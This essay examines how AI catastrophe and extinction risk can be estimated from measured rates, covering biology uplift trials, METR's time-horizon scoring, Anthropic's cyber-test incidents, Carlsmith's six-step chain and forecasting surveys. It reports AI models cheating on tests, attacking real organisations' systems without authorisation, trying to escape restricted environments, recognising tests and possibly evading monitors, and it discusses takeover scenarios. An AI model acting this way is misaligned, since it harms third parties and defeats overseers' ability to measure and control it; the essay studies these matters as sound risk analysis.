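The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference. People with AI help did better at growing cells, one of the separate tasks (69 against 55 per cent), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low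 completion rates, Hong and colleagues chose to pool the tasks, and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The full conditional probability is the chance that a novice completes the core tasks, given mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off, 39 four-hour sessions, no human guidance and a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Someone acting alone would have to obtain the equipment and materials, do the work without those simplifications and combine the tasks, and each of those steps would need its own measurement.

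Unlike AISI's test, the trial had a control group. Some novices succeed without AI, so calculating the risk that AI *adds* requires the difference between the two groups' success rates. Jackson and colleagues expect the success rate without AI to become harder to observe as people use AI for more of their ordinary work, until researchers can measure it only by recruiting volunteers and keeping AI away from them.

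### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model ran for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

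The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depends on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

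The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of one length, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheats. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent (40 out of 70) if the cheats are left out. If the aim is to measure what the model can do honestly, the results of the 30 cheated attempts are unknown, like the hidden coin's dark tosses, and the honest success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. Leaving the cheats out assumes that cheating was unrelated to whether the model could have succeeded honestly. That is hard to believe, since leaving them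 out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

Running the same test again would make all three figures more precise without bringing them together. METR could narrow the gap by fixing the bugs that made cheating possible. It could also vary the instructions, since it believes that their wording affects how often models cheat. The full conditional therefore includes METR's instructions and its standard agent software, as well as the model, the task length and the scoring rule. (OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version of it.)

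The right scoring rule depends on the next step in the risk calculation. A stolen answer is a failure if that step requires working research software, but cheating may count as a success if the step requires only that the model achieve its goal. AISI, which defines cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, reports that every model it has tested for such behavior attempted it. METR usually scores a run with cheating as a failed trial, whereas a study of AI systems that exceed their authority would count it as an instance of that behavior.

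### Incidents and their denominators

AI companies' own records cover far more runs than any experiment, but choosing a denominator for them is harder. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during cyber tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, six of which Anthropic found by searching transcripts from cyber tests that might have had internet access. It then searched a much larger collection. It also simulated a similar situation and counted severely harmful actions, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person.

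| What the count covers | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 150 simulated runs by Mythos 5 | 82% | About 4 in 5 |

The last rate is more than 50 million times the middle one. The rows count somewhat different events, but most of the gap comes from the denominators. Nearly all of the 481 million transcripts come from runs in which the model had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. Every simulated run gave the model both, and an automated auditor was trying to elicit bad behavior. A risk calculation might need the probability of an attack given that a model unexpectedly has internet access and can't solve its task within the rules. Neither the searches nor the simulation provides this probability, because nobody has counted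 how often real runs put a model in that position.

Public incident records have larger gaps. The AI Incident Database's description of the AISI case, *Incident 1633*, gives the 19 actions but not the 122 runs. Jackson and colleagues report worries that developers publicize successes more readily than failures, and that many reports don't record which tools or abilities the AI system used. It can also be hard to tell how much of an attack an AI system carried out and how much people did. Such records can prove that something is possible, but an increase in reports might mean more incidents, more AI use or more diligent reporting.

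### Carrying a rate to another setting

A rate has *transportability* if it holds in a setting other than the one where researchers measured it. Often the overall rate doesn't carry over but the rates for particular kinds of case do, and then one can reweight them. If x stands for a kind of case, the rate in the new setting is

P_new(outcome) = Σ P_test(outcome | x) × P_new(x),

where the sum runs over all kinds of case. The formula requires that each kind of case has the same rate in both settings, that someone knows how common each kind is in the new setting, and that the test included every kind that occurs there.

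Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in 30 per cent of tasks that have no permitted solution and in 0.1 per cent of other tasks. A test in which half the tasks are impossible would give a rate of about 15 per cent. In ordinary use, the rate would be 3.1 per cent if 1 in 10 tasks were impossible, and 0.13 per cent if 1 in 1,000 were. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation arise when customers use its models, so outsiders can't convert its 82 per cent into a rate for ordinary use, even if they trust the figure completely.

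The same problem arises with safeguards. AISI and Hong et al. both switched off protections that public users normally face. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Applying a rate measured without filters to the public product assumes that the filters make no difference, which is almost certainly false. But some people use models without the filters, including researchers at AI companies and testing bodies. AISI warns that capable agents may cause harm in these settings. The unfiltered rate may be closer to the right one for calculating risk there.

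Applying a rate measured in a test to real work assumes that the model can't tell the two apart or behaves the same way in both. In Anthropic's simulation, whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its written reasoning correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. Tests overstate the danger if models are more reckless when they think nothing is real, and understate it if models behave well because they suspect they are being watched. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test it was in. In the AISI case, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that it seemed "more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". (GitHub is a site where programmers share code.) The agent still appears to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise, though AISI says its evidence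 on what the agent believed is mixed.

Researchers can study these differences by changing one feature of a setting at a time. Anthropic restarted a recording of an attack by its model Opus 4.7 from various points and edited what the model saw. With no edits, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69 per cent of restarts. With added evidence that the company was real, the rate was 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model and this situation, anyone who wants to apply the rate elsewhere needs to know how clearly operators forbid such actions, because that affected the rate much more than evidence that the company was real.

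Sometimes even the ranking of two models differs between kinds of tasks. AISI reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, makes unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI finds that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope and, in realistic browsing and office settings, significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both organizations may be right about the tasks they used, but neither result alone is enough to determine which model is safer on a third kind of task.

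A company can check one transfer directly by predicting a model's behavior before release and observing it afterward. OpenAI has used a simulation of deployment to forecast changes in how often GPT-5.6 produces disallowed content. Comparing such forecasts with the behavior of released models would show how far these simulations can be trusted, at least for behavior that is common and easy to recognize.

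### Measurements that go out of date

Applying a measured rate to a newer model assumes that its abilities and inclinations are similar. Abilities can change quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges in one set of cyber tests rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial may not give a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, because AI tools for biology have improved since 2025 and people are getting better at using them.

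Inclinations can become safer. Anthropic tested whether models would try to get out of their restricted environment and recorded attempts in 59 per cent of runs by Mythos 5, 15 per cent by Opus 5 and none by Mythos 5.1. This may be progress, but the tests count only the misbehavior that researchers notice, so the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share they catch. METR says that it could become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To tell improvement from concealment, researchers need to measure the share they catch separately, for example by planting bad behavior in some runs and checking how much of it they detect.

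People's responses also change the conditions. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, so its July setup is unlikely to recur there. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume a fixed attack against a fixed defence, while in practice attackers and defenders can both change their methods within hours. A rate that includes human responses applies in a new setting only if people there are about as alert and well equipped. In July, one careful maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

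Finally, tests that run one copy of a model at a time can't reveal whether the copies share a weakness, as the generators at Fukushima did. They would find the same 1 per cent daily failure rate whether about 10 of 1,000 copies failed each day or a single trigger made all 1,000 fail together on one day in a hundred.

### The COVID comparison

The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* uses COVID-19 to explain what is missing from estimates of p(doom). It separates *proximate* estimates, such as how many patients need hospital care, from *ultimate* ones, such as the share of infected people who die. Hospital data fed epidemiological models, and researchers could check those models against actual deaths. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had put the fatality rate at 10 per cent when it was really 1 per cent, the incoming data would have exposed the mistake. Researchers also have proximate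 measurements for AI, such as how often a safety technique fails, but no tested model connects them to extinction.

The comparison is good, though COVID was less straightforward than the essay implies. Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus, 2,000 of them test positive and 100 die. The fatality rate is 5 per cent of known cases but 1 per cent of infections. Early in the pandemic nobody knew how many infections were going undetected, so epidemiologists had to estimate the total from blood tests of random samples. One country's rate didn't easily apply to another either, because the virus was far deadlier for old people. But epidemiologists could measure a rate for each age group and weight the rates by a country's age distribution, as in the formula above, because the data included infections and deaths at almost every age.

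No test has included the kind of AI system that Hubinger and Coxon worry about, so reweighting can't supply a failure rate for such systems, just as it can't supply a rate for an age group with no patients. The essay is therefore right that failure rates for current models don't give a probability of extinction. But those rates can still disprove a forecaster's definite claim about an earlier step, such as the claim that AI agents never attack real targets without instructions.

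### Containment and recovery

Most measurements so far concern the early steps, in which a model gains an ability or misbehaves. Whether a failure ends in extinction also depends on how people respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a separate term for the last part of that response, the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome given that a catastrophe has occurred. Nobody can measure this probability in trials, but people can test how well they contain and recover from smaller failures.

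To measure containment, testers could have an agent start a harmless imitation of an attack at a random time, without warning the security team, and record whether the team stops it within an hour. If the team succeeded in 45 of 50 exercises, the success rate would be 90 per cent, with an interval of about 79 to 96 per cent. The testers would have to decide in advance whether the hour runs from the first unsanctioned action or from its discovery. AISI shut down its agents within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behavior had begun on 25 July, so the incident counts as a success only if the hour runs from discovery.

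Replaying old incidents takes less work. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of its three main incidents, and one monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's. But a replay can't show what an agent would do after being blocked. In a few further runs, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block, and the blocking system stopped it again, but there were too few runs to estimate how often the model would eventually get past a block.

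Recovery can be measured in a similar way. A hospital or a power company could switch off the AI systems it depends on and record how long its staff take to restore normal service. Incident reports could add real cases if they included the times of onset, detection, containment and recovery, the safeguard that worked, and the number of comparable runs without an incident. Organizations would have to report the failures they contained easily as well as the embarrassing ones, or the sample would be biased. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses involving AI are poorly documented. They suggest validating parts of a risk model separately when nobody can test the whole, and records like these would make that possible for containment and recovery.

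An exercise takes place in a working society, where the team can call for help and the electricity stays on. In a catastrophe, the people who would restore the power might be dead or looking after their families. Using exercise results to estimate the chance of recovering from a catastrophe therefore assumes that responders remain about as effective when the services and people they rely on are failing too. Larger exercises could test that assumption up to the scale of a city or perhaps a country, but not for a disaster that affects every country at once.

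## What a chain of steps implies about the total

Measured rates for early steps, however accurate, don't give a probability of extinction until someone decides how the steps combine and what could happen outside them. Let E be extinction by a stated date, and let A mean that all the measured steps on some path occur by then. The law of total probability gives

P(E) = P(E|A)P(A) + P(E|¬A)(1 − P(A)).

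Researchers can estimate P(A), the probability that every step occurs, by measuring the steps. P(E|A) is the probability of extinction if they all occur, and P(E|¬A) is the probability of extinction if at least one does not. Nobody has data on either of these terminal probabilities, which concern the end state itself.

### Limits on the total

Imagine that an AI system gains a dangerous ability with a probability of 0.3. Given that ability, it escapes its operators' control with a probability of 0.4, and given the escape, it survives the first attempt to shut it down with a probability of 0.5. Then P(A) = 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The limits on the total depend on what one assumes about everything else:

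| Assumption | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction requires all three steps | 0% | 6% |
| Other routes exist, and nothing is known about them | 0% | 100% |
| Other routes carry at most a 5% risk if A doesn't happen | 0% | 10.7% |
| The same, and extinction is at least 10% likely if A happens | 0.6% | 10.7% |

If extinction requires A, its total probability is 6 per cent multiplied by an unknown P(E|A), so it can't exceed 6 per cent. If extinction can also happen without A, other routes could add at most 0.05 × 0.94, or 4.7 per cent, which raises the upper limit to 10.7 per cent.

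Measuring the three steps alone cannot raise the lower limit above zero. Even if all three were certain, people might always prevent extinction from following, and there might be no other route to it. The last row has a positive lower limit only because it assumes a positive minimum for P(E|A), which we cannot establish by testing the earlier steps.

The upper limit is useful only when P(A) is low, and many of the steps researchers can measure are likely to happen somewhere. The probability that matters for a chain is that a step happens at least once before the deadline, which can be much higher than the rate per run. In AISI's July test, agents took unauthorized actions in 8.2 per cent of runs. At that rate, 50 independent runs would have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one. Even an event with a one in a million chance per run is almost certain to happen in 10 million independent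 runs. A low upper limit therefore requires a step that is unlikely to happen even once, and rare steps are the hardest to measure.

The ceiling also has sampling error. If researchers had estimated each of the three steps from 50 independent trials, the 95 per cent interval for their product would run from about 3 to 11 per cent. A cautious analyst who was sure that extinction required all three steps would therefore use 11 per cent as the ceiling rather than 6 per cent.

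### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from AI by 2070 is the best-known calculation of this kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Evidence |
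|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Capability tests show the trend, and time will settle the question |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Investment and use are directly observable |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% | Tests on present models only |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | Tests of much smaller unauthorized actions |
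| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | Exercises with small failures only |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Partly a value judgement |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 5.1 per cent. People can hope to establish only two of the steps, feasibility and incentives, by watching technology and markets. Carlsmith gives those two a joint probability of 52 per cent, so without numbers for the other four, the risk from this route could be anywhere from 0 to 52 per cent. If both steps turn out to be true, the upper limit rises to 100 per cent, and his own estimate rises to about 10 per cent because the remaining four numbers multiply to 0.099.

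No experiment has tested anything close to the step from enormous damage to permanent disempowerment. Whether a comfortable life under AI rule counts as a catastrophe depends on what people value, so even complete knowledge of the future wouldn't settle it.

Reviewers using the same six steps reached very different totals. Thorstad multiplied his probabilities and got one in five million, while others got more than 50 per cent. Carlsmith's later increase, to more than 10 per cent, could have come from any of several steps. Doubling the probability of permanent disempowerment from 40 to 80 per cent would be enough, and so would smaller increases in several other steps.

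His total is also neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of extinction from AI. People could survive permanent disempowerment, so the extinction risk from this route may be much lower than 5 per cent. The six steps leave out the possibility that AI could help someone kill everyone without any AI system seeking power.

### Dependence between steps

The probability that every step in a chain occurs is exactly the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Analysts introduce an error when they measure each step separately and multiply the results as though the steps were independent. If three events occurred 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the time overall, the chance of all three occurring together could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent. It would be 30 per cent if the other two always occurred whenever the rarest one did.

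Steps on the way to an AI catastrophe probably share causes. Suppose someone thinks that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of three failures has a 10 per cent chance, and if it is hard, each has a 90 per cent chance. Each failure has an overall probability of 50 per cent, so treating them as independent gives a 12.5 per cent chance of all three. The correct figure is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, or 36.5 per cent.

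Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this assumption "is rarely justified". For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, so two steps of a cyberattack become easier together. Modelling every such connection quickly becomes impractical, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45. Analysts also have to estimate each correlation they include, usually from very little data.

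Dependence between steps can also lower the total. If an AI system's escape alarms people enough to reduce the system's chance of surviving the first shutdown attempt from 50 to 10 per cent, the probability of the three-step path falls from 6 to 1.2 per cent. An analyst who measured how often shutdowns fail in tests without a prior alarm would miss this reduction.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

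In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky cites this forecast as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone breaks an event into many stages and gives each a moderate probability, so that the product is tiny.

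One cause is that people fail to update on the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won several primaries is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the next stage should be well above 50 per cent. Another is that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability of 95 or 99 per cent. They may also overlook ways to reach the end without passing through every stage. The total then depends heavily on the number of stages. Someone who gives 70 per cent to every stage she feels unsure about gets a total of 34 per cent with three stages, 12 per cent with six and 3 per cent with ten.

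The objection applies to Carlsmith's calculation if he set the probabilities of the later steps too low. His 40 per cent for permanent disempowerment assumes that people have built very capable AI systems, safety has proved hard, and some systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. That figure might be too low, because people would already have failed to prevent so much, or too high, because governments would presumably do almost anything to stop damage on that scale from happening again.

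Naming the fallacy doesn't settle which of these is right. Some events do require many unlikely steps, and multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities then correctly gives a small number. A critic has to show which conditional probability is too low or which route to the event the estimate omits. Trump's victory is weak evidence against the method, because we can learn little about calibration from a single outcome.

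Estimating the probability of the whole event directly is also prone to bias. In a 1982 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Anyone who finds a detailed account of AI takeover convincing could be making the same mistake.

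The reluctance to use extreme numbers can also push an estimate of catastrophe upwards. If survival requires six things to go right and a forecaster gives each a 70 per cent chance, the probability of survival is 12 per cent and the probability of catastrophe is 88 per cent. The direction of the bias depends on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps.

A forecaster can check for some of these problems by merging two neighbouring steps, estimating them as one, and comparing the answer with the product of her two earlier estimates. If they differ a lot, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. In a survey of 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, overall estimates roughly matched the products of the estimates for individual steps. This suggests that dividing the question up didn't drastically lower their answers, although they answered everything in one sitting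 and may have adjusted some numbers to fit others.

### How a survey became 1.6 per cent

The same survey, part of a 2022 essay contest entry, used steps like Carlsmith's but without the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the typical answer for each step gave an 18.7 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by an AI system out of human control. The entry's headline estimate, from the same survey, was much lower, at 1.6 per cent.

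The essay uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations. A computer picked one person's answer for each of the six steps, choosing independently each time, and multiplied the six answers. It repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 per cent, and around 5 per cent of them were at least 50 per cent.

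The products were often low because one low answer is enough to make the total low. If four steps have probabilities of 60 per cent and a fifth has 10 per cent, the product is already down to 1.3 per cent, and a certain sixth step can't raise it again. This is correct, and people who estimate a long chain by intuition may well miss it. But most of the drop to 1.6 per cent came from two choices about how to combine the answers:

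| Way of combining the survey answers | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the totals | 17.3% |
| Shuffle answers between people, then average the totals | 9.6% |
| Shuffle answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

Shuffling assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to her answers to the others. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a probability of 20 per cent and a pessimist gives each 90 per cent. Their totals are 0.006 per cent and 53 per cent, which average about 27 per cent. Shuffling mostly creates imaginary people who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, and the average total falls to 2.8 per cent. If the original pair disagree because of one underlying question, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, almost nobody would hold those mixed views. In the actual survey, the answers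 were only modestly correlated, but that was enough for shuffling to reduce the average by almost half.

The larger drop, from 9.6 to 1.6 per cent, came from using the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does.

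An ordinary average is correct when someone is unsure which of several risks she faces. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent or 33 per cent. Among 200 such worlds, about 100 would have the low risk and 100 the high one. Catastrophe would occur in about 3 of the first group and 33 of the second, or 36 of the 200, so the risk before the flip is 18 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 11 per cent, and anyone who accepted bets on catastrophe at those odds would lose money on average.

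The essay's results show the same inconsistency. Worlds where the risk exceeds 35 per cent have a probability of 7.6 per cent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent, to the total, which is more than 1.6 per cent.

The essay treated the products as descriptions of worlds people might live in, and asked how likely each was. On that reading, the average has to be the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean may still be a reasonable way to summarize the opinions of 42 people, since it has done well in some comparisons of ways to pool different people's forecasts.

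The author had a better argument for looking at the whole spread of results. A homeowner might have a 10 per cent annual risk of fire, or she might know that her risk is 50 per cent if an incompetent electrician wired the house and 1 per cent if he didn't. In the second case, she should find out who did the wiring before she spends much on insurance. Learning whether the risk from AI is 3 or 33 per cent would be similarly valuable, though until someone finds out, the risk is still 18 per cent.

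### Routes that the chain leaves out

Better arithmetic can't account for routes missing from the chain. AIxrisks, a 2026 review, offers one way to test how complete a list of routes is. According to RBC-Ukraine, its researchers screened 3,184 documents and selected 58 works that each describe at least one complete path to human extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia. They found 95 scenarios and sorted them into eight categories.

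In four of these categories, AI takes control of the future, through a single system, several independent systems, a coordinated group of systems or a gradual handover of authority by people. The other four are a totalitarian regime supported by AI, extreme inequality as AI replaces workers, inventions with fatal consequences, and automated war. (RBC-Ukraine's counts for broader groups of categories add up to 64 scenarios, not 95, so they are no guide to how common each type is.)

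Carlsmith's chain covers AI systems that seize power, and perhaps some gradual handovers, but not a person who uses AI to design a lethal virus. It also fits slow decline poorly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with smaller disruptions that accumulate, weakening economies and political institutions until society can't recover. For similar reasons, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* examines several pathways instead of a single "rogue AI".

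Some of these routes matter little for extinction. A totalitarian state needs people to rule over, and most inequality leaves survivors, although either might lead to extinction later, for example through war.

The review can show that a particular chain is incomplete, but not that its own list is complete. The researchers say that the list isn't exhaustive and that the number of scenarios in a category doesn't indicate how likely they are. On the project page for *Solving the Right Problem*, which appears to be the same review, Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute also ask experts to submit works that their search missed.

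A second search could help estimate how many scenarios the first one missed. Suppose one team found 80 scenarios and another, working independently, found 60, of which 48 were on the first team's list. The second team then found 60 per cent of the first team's scenarios. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are about 100, and the two teams missed about 8. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake, where every fish has some chance of being caught. But neither search can find a scenario that nobody has written down, so the method estimates only how many published scenarios both teams missed.

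Even the risks from known routes are hard to add up, because the routes overlap. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave each of 18 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm.

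If each of the 18 had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If they all happened in the same futures, it would be only 10 per cent. At least some would have to happen in the same futures, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to an impossible 180 per cent. The researchers warn against combining the figures into one total, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

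The overlap does not invalidate the upper limit, because the sum of the individual limits is always at least as high as the true total. Seven other routes with at most a 0.5 per cent risk each would add at most 3.5 per cent. But the 5 per cent assumed for other routes in the first example must also cover routes that nobody has listed, and no review of the literature can justify that figure.

### Multiplying the ways survival could fail

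*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI. In *Technical Plateau*, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In *Cultural Plateau*, people stop such AI from being developed. In *Alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist but don't have goals that lead them to destroy humanity. In *Oversight*, some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

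If these are the only ways to survive, humanity is destroyed exactly when all four fail. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. With illustrative failure probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the result is about 30 per cent.

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, and several of his steps each imply that one of these survival stories has failed. If very capable AI becomes feasible, for instance, there has been no technical plateau. But omissions bias the two methods in opposite directions. A chain of steps tends to underestimate the probability of catastrophe because it leaves out other routes to it, while a list of survival stories tends to overestimate that probability because it leaves out other ways to survive.

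The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this point in a published reply. He describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to people and outside anyone's control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives in this future even though AI has not reached a plateau, many systems are misaligned, and people aren't overseeing them. Cappelen and his co-authors count such cases as Oversight, which Dung considers at least an unusual use of the word.

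Whether rivalry between AI systems formally counts as part of Oversight matters less than whether anyone considered it when choosing a number. The estimate that Oversight fails 70 per cent of the time is too high if it ignored such rivalry, even if the definition of Oversight includes it. Adding a fifth story for "every other way to survive" makes the list logically complete, but Dung points out that nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what it contains. If rivalry or something else unlisted would save humanity in a third of the cases where all four stories fail, the 30 per cent in the example falls to 20 per cent.

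Dung proposes using both methods. Adding the probabilities of specific routes to destruction, without double-counting, gives a lower limit on the total probability, and survival stories give an upper limit. The range between them allows for overlooked routes to both destruction and survival. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one calculation must contain a mistake.

This is a sensible way to organize an argument, but the limits are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is a lower limit on AI catastrophe only if any overestimate among his six estimates is offset by underestimates in the others. The 30 per cent is an upper limit only if the four failure probabilities are high enough. Dung's lower limit can be above zero because someone has assigned a probability to the last steps before destruction, for which there is no data. The limits in the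 first example, by contrast, follow from measured steps and stated assumptions.

Dung hopes that considering more scenarios will narrow the range. It will, but the narrowing could also reflect people's unwillingness to give any scenario a probability of zero. Someone who gives each of 20 further survival scenarios a 10 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, will multiply her upper limit by 0.12, whether or not any evidence supports those scenarios.

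### What the risk modellers left open

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop that dealt mainly with narrower questions, such as the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, where more data exist. Even there, the experts didn't agree on how to structure a model. One proposal multiplies the frequency of attempted attacks by the chance that all the steps succeed and by the resulting harm. It is simple enough for people to estimate each part, but it makes dependence easy to overlook.

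The other main proposal uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that directly affect it. This represents dependence directly but requires many more probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

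There is also no agreed test for when a model covers enough scenarios. Jackson and colleagues think many current methods give lower limits on the risk, because they include only part of what could go wrong. Such a model may help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but a regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe needs an upper limit, which requires some account of the scenarios left out.

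Validation remains one of the least developed parts of the modelling, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. The workshop's suggestions included *sensitivity analysis*, in which modellers change one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If a large change in an input hardly affects the total, an error in that input matters little.

Sensitivity analysis of the three-step example shows that the uncertainty lies mainly in what happens after the measured steps. If extinction requires all three steps and its probability after them could be anything from 0.1 to 100 per cent, the total ranges from 0.006 to 6 per cent. Measuring the three steps perfectly would still leave a thousandfold range. Evidence that limited the chance of extinction after a failed shutdown, even to within a factor of ten, would narrow the total more than further tests of whether AI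 systems misbehave.

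## Whether forecasters' track records can stand in for data

Nobody has data on the last steps before extinction, so people who want a probability for them usually ask forecasters. The argument for trusting the answer is that a forecaster who has been well calibrated on hundreds of questions with known outcomes is evidently good at turning evidence into probabilities, and so deserves some trust on a question that nobody will ever be able to score.

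Forecasters' track records can stand in for data only if they are long enough to separate skill from luck and there is reason to think that skill at forecasting elections or oil prices carries over to extinction. They can support a single probability only if forecasters with good records also agree with each other, and those forecasters disagree about the risk from AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts in fields relevant to human survival, such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the others were *superforecasters*, generalists with very accurate records on near-term questions. They made and discussed forecasts in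 four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results for all causes combined. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results for AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Event by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
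|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

The two medians for AI differ by a factor of eight, but the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 12 per cent or more.

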